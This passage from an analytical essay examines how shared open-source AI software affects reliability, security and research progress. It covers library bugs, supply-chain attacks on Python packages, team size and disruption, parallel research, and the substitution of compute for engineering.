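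min(p_train / p_engine, c),

where p_train and p_engine are the two probabilities and the cap c stops a few odd tokens from dominating. This treats the disagreement as a fact of life and compensates for it.

Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines, an AI company, addressed one of its causes a month later. They asked a model the same question 1,000 times, with settings that should always have produced the same answer, and got 80 different ones. The engine had processed the requests in batches of varying size, and its kernels added numbers in an order that depended on the batch size, which changed the rounding. With kernels that always used the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the consistent kernels took 42 seconds to do work that the original kernels did in 26.

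That autumn, Penghui Qi and colleagues found another remedy, which was to return to float16, the more precise 16-bit format that bfloat16 had displaced. Bfloat16, which BigScience had chosen to keep BLOOM stable, was making the mismatch worse. Developers had made it the default for good reasons, then kept it for a kind of training with different needs.

### What bug counts can measure

Several studies have collected bugs from public projects. In 2023, Junjie Chen and colleagues examined 1,000 bugs in four frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. In 2025, Mugeng Liu and colleagues traced 929 bugs in five inference engines to 28 kinds of cause. Florian Tambon and colleagues looked for bugs that give wrong results without an error message. Among 1,168 closed reports about Keras, a simplified interface to TensorFlow, they found 77 that they could reproduce.

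Reuse brings its own problems. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *From Release to Adoption*, read 8,373 reports from 31 software projects that use ready-made AI models. They classified 840 as problems with reusing a model, such as poor documentation or insufficient hardware. Developers took significantly longer to resolve these than other problems.

These counts don't measure failure rates. A popular program gets more bug reports because more people run it, and outsiders can't see the bugs recorded in a company's private code. No study has compared shared and private code on similar work, so there are no measured figures to replace the 2 and 10 per cent in the example.

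The incident reports of LiteLLM, a library for calling many models, give a rare view of ordinary faults in a shared program. Its developers described at least eleven such faults between January and September 2026. In February, a change meant to help users of OpenAI's software broke one function for everyone who used LiteLLM with vLLM. The developers fixed it in about three hours. A company that had written its own code to connect only to vLLM would have had no reason to make that change.

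In July, two releases of LiteLLM, a shared gateway, stopped some users' requests from reusing text that the model had already processed. The answers were still correct, so the problem showed only in the usage figures. For customers who reported it, the share of text reused fell from about 90 per cent to between 25 and 45 per cent, and daily spending doubled or tripled. The fix came after six days. The cause was a poorly documented change in how newer Claude models handle certain messages. Customers use a gateway so that they don't have to follow such changes themselves, and some would probably have made the same mistake without one.

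### Copied code

Sharing can also mean copying a file into another project, which passes on its faults but not later corrections. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how a serious security flaw spread this way. Lumelsky's team at Oligo Security, which sells products that detect such flaws, found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted messages over a network and decoded them with pickle, a Python format that can run code hidden in the data. The team then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. A comment at the top of SGLang's version credited vLLM as the source it was adapted from.

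Each project had to find and fix its own copy of the flawed code, whereas one fix to a shared component would have protected all of their users who updated. Meta fixed its copy in October 2024, vLLM and Nvidia in May 2025, and Modular in June. In November 2025, Lumelsky still considered SGLang's fixes incomplete, and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve had no fix.

It is hard to say how dangerous the flaw was in practice. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for Meta's original version, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo found thousands of open connections of the relevant type on the internet, but only some clearly belonged to inference servers.

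vLLM solved the problem by making its new engine the default, which did not help anyone still running a fork of the old one.

### Attacks through trusted packages

Attackers can also put faults into shared code on purpose. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install software, and gave it the same name as a package that PyTorch's nightly builds needed. Linux users who installed a nightly build between 25 and 30 December could get the malicious version, which collected private files. PyTorch confirmed that the stable releases were unaffected. The developers renamed their package, registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat, and asked PyPI for ownership of the old name.

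The attacks of 2026 were worse because they hit ordinary releases. The March attack on LiteLLM began with a compromised security scanner that the project used to check its code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the index and published a timeline.

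In April, attackers added code for stealing passwords and keys to two versions of PyTorch Lightning, the PyTorch add-on, according to the developers' advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026). LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October, described in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). In November, attackers hijacked the Python package for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI removed the first malicious version after 31 minutes and a second after about eight.

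| Month in 2026 | Package | Time available on PyPI | Known or estimated reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | LiteLLM | 2 h 32 min | More than 119,000 downloads |
| April | PyTorch Lightning | Not stated | Not stated |
| October | LiteLLM | 1 h 44 min | Not stated |
| November | Microsoft Agent Framework | 31 min and about 8 min | About 150 downloads |

Download counts overstate the number of victims, because automated systems often install the same package many times a day. Help Net Security cites two security firms that later linked the March attack on LiteLLM to about 2,500 organisations, including Samsung and Cisco. That is still a large number for a fault that existed for less than three hours. If each organisation had used its own code, an attacker would have had to break into each one separately.

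After the March attack, Nvidia's Jim Fan recommended lean, custom-built software over long chains of dependencies, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. LiteLLM benefited from this approach in May, when attackers compromised the official Python package of the AI company Mistral. It was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use that package. The few lines of code needed to send a request are easy to write and check. Fan's advice is much harder to follow for an inference engine, and a home-made one would have bugs that nobody else is looking for.

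### Safer files, pinned versions and signatures

Safetensors prevents the files that hold model weights from carrying malicious code. It would not have stopped the attacks in the table, where the code came in software that users had chosen to install. It also would not have prevented the flaw that Oligo found, because the engines used pickle for messages, not weights. When the PyTorch Foundation adopted the project in April 2026, co-maintainer Luc Georges called the move a step towards using a safe format everywhere by default, which implies that many people still use other formats.

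Pinning works better against malicious releases. A project that pins its dependencies installs exact versions chosen in advance instead of the newest ones. PyPI recommends a lock file, which also records a checksum for each package so that any change to its contents can be detected. In March, between 40 and 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the latest version automatically. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, had pinned versions and was not affected.

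Users can also set their installer to ignore releases below a certain age, such as three days. Every malicious release in the table with a known time was gone from PyPI within three hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept those releases out.

Waiting to update also delays corrections. Some update tools skip the wait for security fixes, but an ordinary bug can remain for as long as the version stays pinned. A laboratory that had pinned Transformers in September 2024 would have kept computing the wrong average until someone changed the version. Waiting also protects users only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. The March malware was discovered when the package crashed in a user's code editor. If everyone had waited, its discovery would have depended on security companies that scan new packages, as three of them did with Microsoft's toolkit in November.

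A signature lets users check which system made a release, but not whether the release is safe. After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger security checks, and began signing its container images. In October the attackers took control of several engineers' accounts, and LiteLLM acknowledged that its own system had "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature was valid. This time the official container images were also malicious.

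Since some attacks will succeed, organisations can also limit what a malicious package could reach. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advised companies to install packages from an internal collection of approved versions, delete build environments after each job, use credentials that expire within an hour and block connections to unapproved addresses. These measures work even if nobody recognises the malicious code, but they take staff time, which a three-person research group may not have.

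### Patches and independent checks

A fast patch helps only if it reaches the version people are running. In August 2026, a one-line change to LiteLLM caused the program's record of failed requests to roughly double in size with every retry. The developers corrected it on 3 September, but only in the next version, and two days later they declared the uncorrected version stable. Between 7 and 9 September, one customer's servers repeatedly ran out of memory and thousands of requests failed. The developers then added the correction to the stable version. A patch isn't enough after a theft of passwords and keys, because the attacker can still use them until someone replaces them.

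Tests can catch a fault before release if someone knows what to compare. Running the same batch whole and in pieces reveals the gradient-accumulation error within minutes, but few people thought to do it. Even the speedrun's statistical test did not detect that the window_size setting was being ignored.

Comparing two independent implementations can reveal a fault even when nobody has guessed where it is. Teams can run a small model in both programs and investigate any difference too large to be rounding error. This would have exposed the flawed average only if the second program had computed it correctly, and most programs did not. The check is even weaker when the second program borrows files from the first.

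If the twenty teams build a second program solely to check the first, and it catches 80 per cent of the first program's serious faults, the chance that all twenty fail together drops from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The expected square of the number of failures falls from 8 to 1.6, well below the 5.8 for separate code. If the second program takes another 15 engineer-years, that is less than a tenth of the 165 that sharing saved in the earlier example.

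## Do small or large teams gain more from shared code?

In the last example, writing a second program to check the first took 15 engineer-years, which would occupy a team of five for three years. A company with 500 engineers couldn't finish in the eleven days that simple division gives, because 500 people cannot usefully write one program together. A team's size affects how much engineering it can do, how many chips it can pay for, and how much of its time goes into keeping its members informed. Shared code reduces the engineering work and can reduce the time spent on communication, but teams still need money for chips.

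### Five people and fifty

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, counted the pairs of people in a team who may need to talk to each other. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, which is 10 for a team of 5 and 1,225 for a team of 50.

Suppose each pair needs half an hour of conversation a week. Somebody in the team of 5 then spends 2 hours a week talking, and somebody in the team of 50 spends 24.5. If everyone works 40 hours, the whole team has

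n × (40 − 0.5(n − 1))

hours left for other work. This comes to 190 hours for 5 people and 775 for 50. The maximum is 820 hours, at about 40 people, so hiring the last ten makes the team slower. Brooks famously observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly for this reason and partly because somebody has to train the newcomers.

Large organisations get round the problem by dividing up the work. If the 50 people form ten groups of five, and one person in each group talks to the other groups, they need only 145 links and keep 1,855 of their 2,000 hours. But this works only if each group can do its part without knowing the details of the others' work, so the groups have to agree on how their pieces of software fit together.

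A shared codebase settles many of these agreements in advance. Two researchers who use PyTorch don't need to discuss how to represent a matrix or compute a gradient. A large company can get the same benefit by telling all its employees to use a private framework. Open code extends the benefit to people who have no common employer and may never meet. By April 2026, 36 people had set NanoGPT speedrun records. They could form 630 pairs, but a newcomer could learn most of what mattered from the current script and its logs.

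### The same free software in two budgets

The same engineering savings are a much larger share of a small team's budget than of a large laboratory's. Suppose an engineer-year costs $200,000, and a team needs 10 engineer-years to write its own training software or 1 to adopt a shared version. The small team has five researchers and the large laboratory has 500. All figures are hypothetical and in millions of dollars for one year.

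| | Small team, own software | Small team, shared software | Large laboratory, own software | Large laboratory, shared software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Researchers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Computing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1,002 | 1,000.2 |

The small team and the large laboratory each save $1.8 million by using shared software. The saving is 45 per cent of the small team's budget but less than 0.2 per cent of the laboratory's. With $2.5 million in funding, the small team could not start without the shared software.

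The small team's computing bill is $1 million with or without shared software. If its idea needs ten times as much computing, its total cost with shared software rises to $11.2 million, and free software no longer determines whether the team starts.

Later improvements to the software benefit the large laboratory more, at least in dollars. An upstream change that makes training 2 per cent cheaper saves the laboratory $18 million a year and the small team $20,000. Private engineering also pays off at the laboratory's scale, as with DeepSeek's engine, because a 1 per cent improvement saves the laboratory $9 million a year, enough to pay for 45 engineer-years.

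### What four organisations had to work with

Real organisations broadly fit this pattern. EleutherAI's 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters, has 17 authors. They trained the model for 1,830 hours on 96 Nvidia A100 chips. BigScience, which trained BLOOM the same year, had more than 1,000 participants and used 384 A100s.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, listed 43 authors on its 2024 paper about the first OLMo model. It later estimated that training Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model lists roughly 200 contributors, about 150 of them in research and engineering. Training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

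DeepSeek and Ai2 both assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour. The last column applies that price to all four models, although the A100 is a slower chip and prices in 2022 were different.

| Organisation | People | Chips | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI (GPT-NeoX-20B) | 17 authors | 96 | 176,000 | $0.35 million |
| BigScience (BLOOM) | More than 1,000 participants | 384 | 1.08 million | $2.2 million |
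| Ai2 (Olmo 3) | 43 authors on the first OLMo paper | 1,024 | 1.38 million | $2.8 million |
| DeepSeek (V3) | About 200 contributors | 2,048 | 2.79 million | $5.6 million |

The headcounts are only roughly comparable, since a BigScience participant might have contributed a few evenings, while most of DeepSeek's contributors were employees. DeepSeek's cost figure also excludes salaries and all the experiments before the final run.

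EleutherAI built its training software on Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and BigScience used a combination of the two. Ai2 relied on PyTorch's own tools for splitting a model across chips. All three still needed outside help with computing power. The cloud company CoreWeave provided EleutherAI's chips, and BigScience received time worth an estimated €3 million on a French public supercomputer. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million for a project led by Ai2 to build open models.

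DeepSeek had its own chips, and its engineers wrote their own training framework, HAI-LLM. Given the two budgets, we would expect this from the organisation with the largest computing bill, but four cases are too few to establish a rule.

BigScience also shows how a very large group can limit the coordination it needs. A thousand people make 499,500 possible pairs of collaborators, but BigScience divided its participants into about 30 working groups. Hugging Face says that just over half a dozen of its full-time employees prepared and ran the training, with help from engineers at Nvidia, Microsoft and elsewhere. So the team that depended most on the shared training code was about as small as EleutherAI's.

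### Do small teams have the new ideas?

Free software lets more small teams take part, which matters more for progress if small teams tend to produce ideas that large ones miss. A well-known study, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, 2019), suggested that they do. It analysed more than 65 million works from 1954 to 2014, which the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* lists as 44 million articles, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects.

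Their measure, the disruption index, looks at how later work cites a paper. If later papers cite it and ignore the earlier studies it built on, the paper seems to have opened a new direction. If they cite it together with those studies, it seems to have developed an existing one. The index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. It runs from −1 to 1. For example, if 6 later papers cite only the paper, 4 cite both and 10 cite only its references, D is (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1.

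The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reports that disruption falls steadily as teams grow. As team size rose from one to fifty, the average disruption rank dropped by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but their papers were 72 per cent more likely to be highly disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work.

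Some of this reflects the kind of work that small teams choose. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, about two thirds of the effect remained. Each extra team member lowered D by only 0.00018, but the researchers explain that most papers score close to zero, so a small change in D can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking.

The software results are weak evidence about AI. Wu and colleagues counted one project as citing another if a core member of the first had forked the second's code while working on the first. Only 26,900 of the 16 million projects entered the resulting network, and 69 per cent of those had the maximum score of 1. Most people use shared AI code such as PyTorch by installing it without forking it, which would create no link. The results for papers are also weak evidence about AI. Computer science and engineering were the only consistent exceptions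 to the pattern, possibly because researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences and the database covered only journals.

Critics have since attacked the index itself. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, pointed out that reference lists have grown longer over the years, which lowers D regardless of what the papers contain. They found that team size had a very small effect, which turned positive for teams of eight or more. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this result depended on counting citations for only five years. They argued that small teams' work takes longer to attract attention, and found that small teams' advantage returned when citations were counted for ten years or more.

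Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran the comparison under many equally defensible sets of assumptions. They found a robust advantage for small teams but doubted it was large enough to matter in practice. Lin and Wu (2023), in *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, instead measured whether papers and patents introduced a new concept. Larger teams were less likely to introduce one, but the correlation with team size was only −0.002 for papers and −0.03 for patents, so team size hardly helps predict which work will be original.

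The most serious challenge came in October 2026 from *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026). Huang and Xie analysed 47 million papers and argued that the small-team advantage comes largely from the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, and each additional reference makes a later paper more likely to cite both the team's paper and one of its references. Suppose the paper in the example above had listed two more references, which 3 of the 6 papers in F also cite and which add 20 papers to R. D would fall from 0.1 to (3 − 7)/40, or −0.1, although the paper's content is the same.

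To correct for this, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until reference lists were of similar length across team sizes. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for 2 years or for 30. They also designed an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, solo papers score 0.19 on average and papers by ten or more authors score 0.25. The new index ranks a Nobel-winning paper above a random ordinary paper 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the original index.

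The new index may partly measure fame. Most papers that cite a very famous result won't also cite any particular one of its references, so famous papers tend to score highly, and larger teams' papers attract more citations. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding people to a team makes its work more disruptive, and they studied only papers. Still, after this exchange, it would be unwise to justify free AI software by saying that small teams are the natural source of new ideas. It is safer to argue that free software lets more teams of any size try their ideas.

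### How much research can run in parallel?

Adding research teams speeds up research only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do these at the same time and combine the results. This point is central to the economist Phil Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Two factories with the same equipment make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would have.

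Economic models usually assume some diminishing returns from adding researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that progress grows with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, so ten times as many researchers make progress 5.6 times as fast, and a thousand times as many make it 178 times as fast. Trammell objects that such models put no limit on how fast progress can go. He writes that no number of today's engineers joining a robot factory could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

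He proposes that the tools and methods of the time, which he calls "parallelization technology", limit how much research effort anyone can use at once. The effective number of researchers is the smaller of R, the number available, and P, the largest number the tools can keep usefully busy. If P is 100 times today's number of researchers, then under the 3/4 rule a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 32 times faster, not 178.

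The ceiling matters most if AI systems take over AI research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more automated researchers, who would find still better algorithms, and progress might keep accelerating. Trammell distinguishes three cases, according to how fast P rises:

| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the number of effective researchers | It accelerates as the usual models predict |
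| More slowly than the number of researchers, but faster than technology in general | It still accelerates, but less quickly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising |

Nobody knows which case applies, because hardly anyone has tried to measure P.

Trammell's example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's agent teams, software that lets many AI agents work on one project. A shared codebase seems to qualify too, because it lets people work on the optimizer and the attention kernel separately, test both changes in the same program and merge the ones that work. Contributors to the speedrun worked this way, though most had no other connection to each other.

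Shared code can also help with what Trammell calls serial depth, the part of research that has to happen in order. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, faster software can reduce the total time, but extra researchers can't. The original speedrun program took 45 minutes per run, so ten runs in a row would take seven and a half hours. At the October 2026 record of 6.7 seconds, ten would take 67 seconds, not counting preparation.

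Shared code does less to prevent duplicated thinking. People who start from the same script may all look for improvements in the same places, as the speedrun contestants did while the CPUs sat idle for two years. The problem is worse for AI agents because copies of one model have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

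Raising the ceiling once is also different from raising it continually. Trammell expects a large one-time jump when machines replace human researchers, because new agents can start with the same knowledge and exchange code and experiment logs without training. The move from many frameworks to PyTorch was probably a smaller jump of this kind, and the field can't repeat it. To keep pace with a fast-growing number of agents, the shared tools would have to keep getting better at dividing and merging work.

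Trammell proposes an experiment to find the group size at which additional AI agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. Starting every group from the same point and stopping them at the same time would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the tendency of a problem to get harder as people solve the easy parts. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much those tools can increase the useful group size.

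A small addition would test shared code directly. Researchers could run each group size twice, once with a common repository and set of logs and once with a private copy for every agent. Both runs would need the same total number of chips, or the effect of sharing would be mixed up with the effect of computing power. If 16 agents with a common repository got much further than the best of 16 isolated ones, the repository would count as parallelization technology. Researchers should also check that the agents actually read the repository, since Prime Intellect's agents often failed to look at new public submissions.

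### When agents do some of the work

AI agents make it harder to say how large a team is. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that, as of mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of coding agents for every human workday. Until June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans had worked.

A workday here means eight hours of running time, so 3.1 workdays come to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. OpenAI measured time, not output, although Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of research output per human day. An agent may finish a day's programming in an hour, or spend the night watching a training run that a person would have checked twice. People also had to step in at least once in more than half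 of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Individual use varies widely around the average. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes everyone in the research organisation, even project managers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that, across the whole company, the top 1 per cent of daily users were already running more than 60 agent-hours a day in June. One of them could have more agents working than the rest of a small team combined.

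Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. This count includes weekends and holidays, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3.1 figure.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, surveyed researchers and found that the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. A team of ten would therefore value six people with agents about as much as ten without, which makes each person with agents worth about 1.7 people without them. If an agent-workday were worth a human workday, the August ratio would make each person with agents worth 4.1 people without them, and the team should be willing to give up seven of its ten members. The answers are opinions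 about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that counting agent-hours as staff time greatly exaggerates a team's size.

Headcount alone now understates how much work a team can do. Five people with agents may do the work of eight or nine, and they avoid some of the coordination work that Brooks described because the agents don't all need to communicate with one another. But each person has to direct several agents and check their work, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

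Agents also move part of a team's costs from wages to computing, which free software doesn't make cheaper. If the five researchers in the earlier budget used agents as much as OpenAI's median researcher did in August, they would spend about $750,000 over 250 working days at list prices. OpenAI puts the median researcher's October usage at $2,400 a day. At that rate, the five would spend $3 million a year, more than their total budget of $2.2 million.

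## Is AI progress limited by engineering, by ideas or by computing power?

How much shared code helps a project depends on whether computing power, engineering skill or good ideas are in shortest supply. The five researchers in the last example were short of computing power, so free software could not keep them within their budget. Another team might have plenty of chips but nobody who can keep a training run going, or have the chips and the engineers but no good idea to test.

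Suppose a project takes twelve months. The team spends six of them writing and debugging software, two working out what to try, and four waiting for experiments to finish. A shared codebase that cuts the software work by two thirds saves four months. If the team instead spends one month on software, one on ideas and ten waiting for chips, the same codebase saves about three weeks.

If engineering is the main limit on AI progress, tools that save people's time, such as PyTorch and Transformers, should speed it up a great deal. If good ideas are scarce, the same tools mostly lead to more experiments with existing ideas, although some of the newcomers they attract may have better ones. If chips are scarce, saving people's time changes little, but code that gets more out of each chip has the same effect as adding chips. For example, an attention kernel that halves the chip time of every experiment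 lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments.

### Replacing chips with engineers

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to produce an output. One common type has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If engineering effort L and computing power K have equal weights, research output is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

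Let both inputs start at 1, so that output is also 1. Then engineering effort rises tenfold, perhaps because better shared tools let each engineer do ten times as much, while computing power stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and output becomes

Y = 1 / (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8.

If the inputs are perfect substitutes, output is their average, (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Y = √(LK), the Cobb-Douglas case, and output is √10, or about 3.2.

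| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the engineering | Output with 100 times the engineering | Ceiling with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | None |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, more engineering alone can at most double output. After the tenfold increase in engineering effort, doubling that effort again raises output from 1.8 to 1.9, while doubling the number of chips instead raises it to 3.3.

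This function has no separate place for ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add a second equation in which the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ.

Here F is research effort, which combines labour and computing power as above, θ is a constant, and λ allows for some loss when people work in parallel. The exponent φ describes how hard ideas are to find. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

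Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 1, and better tools raise F from 1 to 1.8. Progress is 1.8 times as fast at first. By the time algorithms are 3.3 times as good, the percentage rate of improvement has fallen back to its original level, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Without the new tools, the rate at that point would have been 55 per cent of its original level, so the tools still help, but a single improvement in them can't keep the rate above its original level indefinitely.

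### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. If laboratories keep their costs down, then

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of computation. When chips become cheap relative to staff, a laboratory that can easily replace people with chips should buy many more chips per employee.

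In their baseline model, σ was 2.58. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of computation, a laboratory uses six times as much computing power per employee. Engineering and chips would then be good substitutes, and labour-saving shared code would be valuable even to a laboratory with few chips.

The alternative model counts experiments instead of raw computation. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need some experiments close to the size of the best current models. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which inputs are used in fixed proportions.

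The two results conflict because computation became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of computation halves but the best models need ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Laboratories used far more computation per employee as its price fell, so computation and employees look like substitutes. But laboratories also kept paying for increasingly expensive experiments when they could have hired more people, so experiments and employees look like complements.

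Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every laboratory's research computing was always a third of its training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run, but the alternative model relies on changes in that number, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline model has better data, but taking the size of the AI models into account changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline model were correct.

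The data also combine everyone on the payroll into one total, so even a perfect estimate of σ from them would not show whether a laboratory was short of engineers who could build experiments or of researchers who knew which ones to build.

The value of σ also affects whether automated AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu find this plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the automated researchers run short of experiments, and progress can accelerate without limit only if φ is above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible.

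### How fast do methods improve?

Another approach is to measure algorithmic progress, or how much less computation is needed to reach the same performance. In an influential 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given performance fell to about a third each year, so a training run that took 1,000 chips would take about 111 two years later. They also concluded that growth in computing power had improved language models more than better methods had.

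Most later estimates are higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed them in its newsletter:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Scher, 2025 | 16x (median) | 2x to 200x, around a best guess of 20x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 2x to 50x across families of models |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x |

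The review's own best guess is about 10x a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth lies between 2x and 50x.

These ranges are wide partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and partly because benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which leaves little to compare over longer periods. Some researchers pick a level of performance and look for models that reached it with less and less computation. This can give absurd results when there are few models to choose from. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

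Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data, which also requires assumptions. One of these studies assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, of the elasticity study, argued that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. The estimates also largely miss progress in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, because there is little public data on how much computation post-training uses.

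It still seems likely that training efficiency improves several-fold each year, since different methods support this estimate. In a simpler comparison, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained with about the same amount of computation as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

### Old ideas on larger computers

The designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't differ enough to make algorithmic progress of 10x a year easy to believe. The models came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the methods behind the newer one would have to be about a million times as efficient. This weakens one reason to think that researchers keep finding valuable ideas and that shared code could speed up AI by spreading them.

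*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared Transformers, the attention-based models in use today, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM when trained with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. A thirtyfold increase in computation therefore made the efficiency gain from the same invention about four times as large.

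If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the total gain would exceed 20,000x. Most of it would come from the move to Transformers and from DeepMind's finding, published in 2022, that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The remaining improvements added little. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones, which help more as laboratories buy more chips.

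This would also affect who gains from shared code. The three university researchers and a large company can load the same Transformer from the same library, but the company gets a much larger improvement over the older design because it trains at a larger scale.

The figure for 10²³ operations is a bold extrapolation, however. Gundlach and colleagues had little computing power. Their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, five orders of magnitude fewer, and their LSTMs were smaller still. At the scale of these experiments, their analysis implies progress of 2.23x a year, well below the 10x in Epoch AI's review.

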